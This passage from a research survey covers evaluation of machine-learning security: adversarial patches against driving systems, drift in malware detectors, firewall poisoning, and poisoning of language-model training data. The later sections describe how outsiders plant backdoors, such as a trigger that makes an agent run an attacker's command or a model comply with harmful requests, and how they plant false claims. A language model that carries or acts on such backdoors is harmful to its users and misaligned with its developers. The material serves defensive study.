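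The gap can also help the attacker. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 22 metres to stop. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on an academic detector, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that first detects the sign at 10 metres will display it before passing, so the attack fails by their measure. But if the car relies on the sign to start braking, it will still run past the stop line, because even braking twice as hard it would need 11 metres to stop. A car that had already recognised the sign from 50 metres away would have enough room.

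Simulators let testers study these effects without endangering anyone. The tester sets the weather, the speed and the position of the sign, lets the system drive, and counts collisions or missed stops. In a simulator, unlike in a test on recorded video, each decision the system makes changes what the camera records next. The result depends on how closely the simulated images, brakes and road users resemble real ones.

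Simulation is also useful for testing newer driving systems built on vision-language models, which can explain their decisions in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several such camera-only systems in the CARLA simulator, using adversarial patches made without access to the models' parameters. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether patches made for one such system also work on another. Both papers treat resistance to physical patches as an unsolved problem. The findings about memory in commercial cars may not apply to these systems, because a model that maps images directly to driving decisions need not keep a separate record of signs.

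Researchers carried out all the successful attacks on commercial cars described above as tests, and none of these studies documents a malicious attack on a vehicle in ordinary traffic. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because stickers designed to look like graffiti would be easy to mistake for vandalism, and investigators might attribute a missed sign to an ordinary recognition error.

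## Malware detectors tested on later samples

Malware authors try to evade detectors every day, and the harmless software that detectors check keeps changing too. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, processes about 1.8 million samples a day (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *McNdroid*). That is too many to examine by hand, so researchers train classifiers to tell malware from harmless programs. By 2018, published scores suggested that the problem was nearly solved for Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced much of this success to how researchers had chosen their test data.

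### Training on samples from the future

Ten-fold cross-validation, a common test, divides a dataset at random into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, a detector tested on an app from March 2014 has probably trained on apps from December 2016, an advantage no detector has in real use. This advantage matters because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family into the training set, whereas a detector in real use also faces families that appear after its training.

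Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three. One of the detectors they tested, DREBIN, assigns weights to many features, such as the permissions an app requests. Another, MaMaDroid, models the sequence of an app's calls to Android functions.

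The table gives their F1 scores. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches (called sensitivity in medicine):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
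| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. The third row is misleading because, if the malware is older than the harmless apps, a detector can score well by recognising which version of Android an app was written for.

From these results, the researchers derived three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
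2. In each test period, the malware and the harmless programs must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share that the detector will meet in use.

They also proposed a single number for comparing detectors that decay at different speeds. The area under time (AUT) averages a score f over N test periods, here months:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [ f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁) ] / 2

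where k runs from 1 to N − 1. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, the AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a deep network using DREBIN's features 0.64. Going by the best scores in the original papers, MaMaDroid would have come first.

AUT is an average, so it doesn't show when the failures happen. A detector that stays at 0.6 has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, but a company that retrains every few months would prefer the second, which scores higher at first. In this test, DREBIN did better than the deep network for the first few months and worse after that.

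### The share of malware in the test set

The third rule matters because a detector's precision depends on how common malware is, just as the precision of sepsis alerts depended on how common sepsis was. For example, a detector tested on 10,000 programs might catch 95% of the malware and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless programs.

| Malware in the test set | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | F1 |
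|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 950 | 450 | 68% | 0.79 |

The detector is equally good in both rows. A researcher who reports the first row to a company whose programs resemble those in the second understates the number of false alerts per correct alert by a factor of nine.

If malware makes up enough of the test set, a detector's F1 score can stay high despite severe decay. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, DREBIN had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 on the later apps. A program that labels every app as malware would score 0.95 on that test. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported its best F1, 0.99, on a dataset with 86% malware.

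The right share of malware in a test set depends on where the detector will run. Estimates for Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. Among desktop software downloads, most of the web addresses involved are malicious.

The rule applies only to the test set, so developers may still adjust the share of malware in training. Increasing it from 10% to 50% raised MaMaDroid's AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. Missed malicious apps fell from 5,689 to 2,689, but false alerts rose from 274 to 4,160.

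### Larger and newer collections

Later studies confirm that detectors decay, but the speed varies. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 in an extended version of *TESSERACT* and again found that fair testing could lower measured performance by up to 50%. They found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps up to 2025. Kamol and colleagues assembled 858,859 apps and described each by its files, its behaviour when run, and the calls between its functions. The table shows F1 in per cent for LightGBM, which uses boosted decision trees, as Epic's revised sepsis model does.

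| Study and features | Training period | Nearer test years | Later test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues, files | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Kamol and colleagues, files | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Kamol and colleagues, behaviour | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Kamol and colleagues, function calls | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Kamol and colleagues, best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

In the study by Haque and colleagues, the share of malware that LightGBM missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%, while false alerts stayed below 3%. The researchers think harmless apps change less than malware does. An operator who watches only for complaints about false alerts would not notice the rise in missed malware. About 37% of the apps in the study are malware, so its F1 scores are not comparable with those of Pendlebury and colleagues, but the share of malware missed does not depend on the proportion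 of apps that are malware.

Scores declined unevenly, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering in 2019 to 2022, and dropping again between 2023 and 2024. A good result on one later year's samples is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on the next year's.

In the study by Kamol and colleagues, detectors based on behaviour decayed as badly as those based on files, although one might expect malware to change its files more easily than its behaviour. Detectors that combined the features did best in the later years. That advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers report the best of several ways of combining the features for each test period, and a developer would have to choose one in advance. They also dropped apps for which any of the three kinds of analysis failed, which may have removed some of the malware that resists analysis.

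Part of the loss comes from a decision threshold that doesn't suit the later samples. The file-based detector's area under the curve fell only from 98% to 82%, then rose to 84%, so the detector still usually scored malware higher than harmless apps. A better threshold could recover some of the lost F1, but finding one requires recent labeled samples.

Test results also depend on the dataset. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports "striking discrepancies" in performance between two widely used collections of Android malware from the same period. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports a severe monthly decline on one dataset, a mild one on another and none on two more. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026)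 reports that the problem also affects Windows detectors. Testing on one dataset, even in chronological order, is therefore not enough to predict how fast a detector will decay on other data.

### Why malware changes

Some of the change comes from ordinary software development. Android gains new functions and retires old ones, and malware authors adopt new tools as other programmers do. Malware families also emerge and disappear. Of the 1,380 families in the collection by Haque and colleagues, only ten appeared in every year up to 2024.

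Other changes are attempts to avoid detection. Malware authors swap one system function for another that does the same job, or disguise the parts of an app that detectors read. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for instance, obscures its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Testers can't easily distinguish evasion from other causes of drift, because both change the features. Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks on a classifier as an artificial worst case of drift. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied drift and attacks separately, and that how the two interact is still poorly understood.

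### Altered programs must still run

For malware, the set A(x) of permitted versions contains only programs that still do what the original did, because malware that stops working is useless to its author. Changing a single byte may break a program, whereas an attacker can shift any pixel of a photograph by a small amount and still have a valid photograph.

This makes some attacks harder. The gradient may indicate that removing a permission would lower the detector's score, but the malware may need that permission to steal messages. Adding harmless-looking features is usually safer, so an attacker may do that instead, much as spammers added innocent words to their messages. Even this can have side effects, because new code brings other features with it.

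An attacker can change a program much more than a photograph, because nobody judges a program by looking at its bytes. The attacker can even double the program's size, as long as it still works. A certificate that covers only small changes gives little protection against this.

A tester who changes only a program's list of features, without building the changed program, may count evasions that no real program could achieve. A convincing test rebuilds the program, runs it and checks that it still performs its original function. Testers make the opposite error when they try only a few known ways of rewriting programs and treat the failure of those attacks as evidence of robustness. The detector needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, as the image defences did.

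Published results show that working malware can evade detectors, especially those that read files without running them. Kamol and colleagues list disguised code, repackaged apps and substituted functions among the changes that weaken such detectors. Running each program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, reveals more but takes more resources, and it can miss code that does not run during the test or is written to avoid analysis.

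### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A detector that will be used on unfamiliar programs should at least be able to leave them undecided. Conformal prediction allows this with a provable error rate. It returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, so a malware detector's set can contain "malware", "harmless", both or neither.

The method needs a nonconformity score, which measures how unlike the known members of a class a sample is. Any trained detector can supply one. The procedure has three steps:

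1. Keep n labelled samples out of training and compute each one's score for its true class.
2. Choose an error target α, such as 10%, and take the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new sample, include every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee is then

P( the set contains the true label ) ≥ 1 − α

With n = 19 and α = 10%, k is 18. If the new sample comes from the same source as the other 19, its score for the true class is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set leaves out the true label only if the score takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the detector, though a poor detector returns "both" more often.

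The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the samples would be just as probable in any other order. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but samples from a distribution that changes over time are not, because an app built for the Android of 2016 could not have appeared in 2014. If 40% of later malware exceeds the old threshold, the sets contain the right label for only 60% of it, and this can't be detected from the old samples. Attackers violate the assumption more directly by altering a program until the detector scores it like a harmless one.

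The guarantee also holds only on average over all samples. If 10% of programs are malware, a detector that labels every program harmless reaches 90% coverage without detecting any malware. Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this, because the set then contains the right label for at least 90% of malware and at least 90% of harmless programs. This guarantee still depends on exchangeability within each class.

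### Rejecting unfamiliar samples

Transcend, a 2017 system, uses the same scores to identify when a detector may be unreliable. According to Herzog and colleagues, its successor, Transcendent, compares a new sample with labelled samples of the predicted class and computes its credibility, roughly the share of those labelled samples that are at least as unusual as the new one. If the credibility falls below a threshold for that class, the system rejects the prediction and leaves the sample to an analyst.

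If the samples are exchangeable, a credibility threshold of 5% rejects at most about 5% of those that truly belong to the predicted class, but it does not guarantee that the accepted predictions are correct. Once the data drift, rejection is a rule of thumb that works if new malware looks unfamiliar. Malware that imitates harmless apps can pass with high credibility.

When Pendlebury and colleagues added a rule of this kind, DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but MaMaDroid's fell from 0.32 to 0.28. With DREBIN, the rule held back 10,283 apps, or about one in seven.

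Rejection can lower F1 if it removes too many correct alerts. Suppose a detector catches 60 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alerts, for an F1 of 0.67. If it then rejects 30 of the correct alerts and 10 of the false ones, F1 on the remaining apps drops to 0.55.

Herzog and colleagues tested ten detectors that learned from newly labelled apps each month, along with four versions of Transcendent, over 30 months to December 2024. Rejecting the least certain predictions lowered F1 for most of the detectors but raised it for all four versions of Transcendent. The detector with the highest F1 never had the most reliable uncertainty ranking. One method, CADE, assumes that errors lie far from the typical members of a class, but its errors were concentrated among samples that looked typical. Recalibrating the confidence scores would rarely help, because it usually leaves their order unchanged,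 and the order determines which samples the system rejects.

### Adjusting the error target after each outcome

Another response to drift is to keep changing the error target. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed such a method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. After each sample, the system learns whether its set contained the true label and updates the target:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

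Here α is the long-run error rate the user wants, αₜ is the target for the current sample, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target from 10% to 9.1%, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises it from 10% to 10.1%. The target stays level if there are nine correct sets for every miss.

This works without exchangeability, even against an attacker who chooses every sample. If the target falls below zero, the system returns all labels and cannot miss, so the target rises again. If it exceeds 1, the system returns no labels, which counts as a miss and lowers it. The target therefore stays within fixed limits, and adding up the updates gives

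| average error over T samples − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γ · T)

For the numbers above, the right-hand side is 91/T. The average error can therefore differ from the 10% target by up to 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 samples, and by up to 0.91 points after 10,000.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee, which covers the long-run average but not the next program or any particular family. The system can meet this guarantee by answering "both" for long stretches, and the misses may all be malware unless the system keeps a separate target for each class. An attacker can also cause a burst of misses and force the system to leave many harmless programs undecided.

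The update also needs the true label soon after each decision. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work in which antivirus verdicts took about a year to become stable. A system that waits for reliable labels reacts about a year late, while one that uses early verdicts controls how often it disagrees with those verdicts, which may be wrong.

### Retraining on data that attackers can supply

The most direct remedy for decay is to retrain the detector on recent samples. Pendlebury and colleagues weighed the benefit of retraining against the number of apps people would have to label over two years. When they labelled only some apps, they chose those the detector was least certain about.

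| Apps labelled each month | Total labelled | DREBIN, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

By one estimate, an average company can label 80 samples a day. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 days, which is longer than the test period. Labelling only the 709 apps with the most uncertain classifications would take nine days and give DREBIN more than half of the possible gain. However, retraining does not always stop the decline. On the main dataset of Herzog and colleagues, F1 trended downwards for every method, even with 400 new labels a month.

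Fresh data also give attackers a way to influence training. Attackers write the malware that the detector learns from, and may also be able to submit harmless-looking files. They usually can't choose the labels, but malware that the labelling process misses is added to the training data as harmless. Language models that train on public web pages have a similar weakness on a much larger scale.

*WAPP* (2026) measures how little poisoned data this can take. It studies web application firewalls, which filter visitors' requests to a website. Such a firewall can learn from live traffic what normal input looks like in each form field and block everything else. The researchers trained one on 990 harmless entries from the username field of a practice website, mixed with malicious requests that an existing firewall had let through, then tried ten attacks.

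| Malicious share of training traffic | Approximate number of malicious requests | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The effect is large because the filter learns which characters a field may contain, and without further checks a few requests can add a dangerous character to the allowed set. The poisoned filter still accepted all 15 legitimate usernames in the test, so a check on ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem.

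The study's defence learns only from successful requests, requires at least 50 different network addresses and 12 hours of traffic, and allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the entries for a field. With these checks, the filter blocked every attack when up to 10% of the traffic was poisoned. But it blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 harmless entries in a comment field. A comment such as "Great product, arrived on time!" was blocked because too few other comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark.

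Lowering the 90% requirement to 10% removed all false blocks in a separate test with 43 usernames, and the filter still stopped all 13 real attacks. But an attacker would then need to get a character into only a tenth of the entries for the filter to accept it. The tests were small and covered only a few fields, so the exact percentages may not hold for other websites.

*WAPP* tests each new rule on separate legitimate and malicious requests before enforcing it. Similarly, the developer of a malware detector can test a retrained version on a fixed set of older samples, whose labels have had time to stabilize, before deploying it. If the retrained detector does worse than its predecessor, the developer can keep the old one. However, this test cannot detect a weakness that an attacker has planted for a program not yet released.

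## Language models trained on poisoned web pages

Like a firewall that learns from live traffic, a large language model learns from data that anyone can supply. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, mostly copied from the public web. In post-training, the second stage, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can rarely tamper with the post-training examples, but they can add to the pretraining data by putting text online, and nobody can read billions of pages to check them.

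Most research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the resulting damage. An outsider must first get poisoned web pages into the collected data and past the developer's filters. The pages must then change the model during pretraining and still have an effect after post-training.

### Buying expired web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined the first of these steps, starting with ten image datasets. One of them, LAION-400M, pairs about 400 million web addresses with captions. It omits the images because of storage expenses and copyright and privacy law, so each user downloads them again from the listed addresses.

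Website owners only rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve different images at the old addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same. At July 2023 prices, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

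To test whether so few images matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. They tried to make the model mislabel one particular image and succeeded 60% of the time. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a particular image as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without poisoning anything that others would use. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only real match belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. This result is reassuring about those two datasets but is little evidence about the others.

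A dataset's maintainers can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes. However, websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which also changes the hashes. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which are probably harmless.

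### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Many language models train on Wikipedia, where volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers use snapshots, which Wikipedia makes twice a month, rather than the live site. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer removes the text a minute later.

An attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a given article. Copying the English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, and the program works through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, so

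next copying time ≈ start of new snapshot + (previous copying time − start of previous snapshot)

If the previous snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40, a new one that begins at 1:00 should reach it at about 10:40. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

An attacker has to edit an article shortly before the snapshot, because volunteers may revert an earlier edit. The researchers used records of how quickly volunteers had reverted past edits to estimate that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and their snapshots are easier to predict.

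Nobody is likely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. These measures would do much less to stop someone who wanted to change only a few hundred articles. The 6.5% figure rests entirely on past records, since the researchers made no edits themselves. Wikipedia could make poisoning harder by waiting a day before it finalises a snapshot and applying any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. The researchers estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

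### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier experiments expressed the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number would be enough regardless of how much clean data the model is trained on.

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the data. They repeated each version with three random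 seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the researchers let the models continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp( average of −ln p over all tokens )

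where p is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the researchers saw no successful attack.

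The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
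| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The same pattern appeared with other kinds of backdoor. The researchers took a half-trained, 6.9-billion-parameter open Pythia model and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also poisoned the post-training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

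### Why a constant number matters

If an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, adding clean data doesn't protect a model. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more pages has to draw on more places where outsiders can write. If the attack instead needed a constant percentage of the data, large models would be harder to poison. An attack that took 7,000 documents against a small model would take 155,000 against a model with 13 billion parameters, and millions against a leading one.

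Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents among clean ones. It probably also matters that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

The result doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a leading commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the number of documents needed could change in much larger models. Writing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In the Pythia experiment, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how the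 poison had been spread through the data.

### From a blog comment to a training document

Someone with 250 documents to place doesn't need to buy domains or edit Wikipedia, since many websites let visitors post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often such a comment would end up in training data. It multiplies three probabilities:

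P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the data for many open models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with short questions and answers of their own, averaging about 38 words, and ran the pages through the software that developers use to prepare training data. The program that strips out menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

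The filters came from Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the filter for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. The overall probability is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would end at once, because 96.6% of pages have no comments. The attacker would post only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments, which is not many for an automated program.

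The estimate understates the difficulty of the attack. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search through about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments, but these defences aren't visible in archived pages. The researchers did not test live defences, because they posted comments only on their own copies of WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Other developers may also filter their data more strictly than the developers of Dolma 3 did.

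The number 250 also may not apply to comments, because the documents that Souly and colleagues used were far longer than a 38-word comment and contained hundreds of random tokens after the trigger. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would create a backdoor. The calculation shows that an outsider can get text into the data at this scale, but not what a working attack would cost.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

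Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of websites. Common Crawl saves a page before the browser has run the code that loads the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

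The researchers also loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran this code. About three quarters of the slots held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The text consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph. Random characters after a trigger, much like the poison in the 250-document experiment, survived in only 1.2% of the pages. Text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived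 in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so most of these backdoors would have lost the phrase that activates them.

Claims in ordinary language survived rewriting much more often than strange strings did. A statement that one company's products are better than a competitor's remained in 65.3% of the rewritten pages. Rewriting can therefore remove strange strings but can't be expected to remove a plausible falsehood, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

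Developers could instead remove comments from web pages or filter them separately from the main text. Current filters mostly assess whole documents, so a malicious comment can get through because the article above it is well written.

### What remains after post-training

Graf and colleagues measured the effect of such claims on a finished model by training five small models on data that favoured one of two rivals, for example Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted name than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many points the poisoned data added to this rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

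| Model size | After pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Post-training, which contained no poison, removed more of the effect in the larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Each score is an average over only 20 new questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

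Even the lowest dose in the study was large by the standards of comment spam. For the biggest model, 0.001% of the data is about 520,000 tokens, or more than 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each, all of which must get through every filter. This dose raised the preference for the promoted name by 11.2 points after pretraining and by 2.3 points after post-training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite relation with model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command whenever a trigger appeared.

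With one kind of trigger, which can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the harmful command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The other trigger was an unusual string, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. It worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, which is to be expected when no test question contains the trigger.

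The two studies differ in what the model had to learn. Post-training contains many ordinary questions and answers, which could easily shift how a model compares two car makers. It contains no examples with the trigger, so it may not remove the backdoor. This explanation is plausible but untested. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount, while in the other study the larger models were trained on more and still lost more of the effect.

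Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant followed it. With the natural trigger, the success rates for the largest model were 92.7% for plain prose and 3.2% for imitation conversations. Plain prose is also harder to filter out because it lacks the recognisable format of a conversation.

These results also suggest that 250 documents aren't enough for every purpose. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the unusual string still triggered the command, but on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run, and runs with intermediate amounts gave uneven results, so it's unclear how many documents a reliable backdoor would need.

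### The effect of poison on ordinary performance

A developer might hope to notice poisoning because the model gets worse in general. Halder and colleagues measured this by training matched pairs of language models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of corrupted tokens, and comparing their perplexity on clean text:

Δ = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1

Over the tested range, the damage approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ C · εᵃ. The constant C and the exponent a both depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

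The simplest theory predicts that damage grows with the square of the amount of poison, ε, which is an exponent of 2. A model trained to the best possible point on clean data is at a smooth minimum of the loss, where small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. A little poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, which raises the loss on clean data in proportion to ε². Reducing the poison to a hundredth would then reduce the damage to a ten-thousandth, whereas with an exponent of 1 the damage would fall only to a hundredth.

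The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which the smooth valley can't explain. Halder and colleagues show how such exponents can arise in a simplified model where much of what there is to learn comes from rare examples. If only a few clean examples bear on some feature, one poisoned example can outweigh them. In one version of their model, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data are scarce relative to the number of features and 1 when they are plentiful. They offer this as a possible explanation for the exponents measured in language models, but it depends on assumptions about training that they have not established.

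The experiments used more poison than a backdoor requires and did not measure whether any attack succeeded. A developer therefore can't use the power law to detect a few hundred poisoned documents. The damage from such a small share of the data would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between training runs.

False information in training data can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to make harmful medical statements, yet it did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. These tests cover a limited set of facts, and an attacker can choose falsehoods on other subjects.

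### Propaganda that chatbots find by searching

In all of these studies, researchers poisoned their own models or simulated the attack. Evidence about real campaigns is harder to interpret. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests.

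A chatbot can repeat the network's false claims even if its training data contained nothing from the network. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and write their answer from the pages they find, a process known as retrieval. When an answer links to one of the network's pages, retrieval is the more likely source. Many people nevertheless took the repeated claims as proof that the network had poisoned the models' training data.

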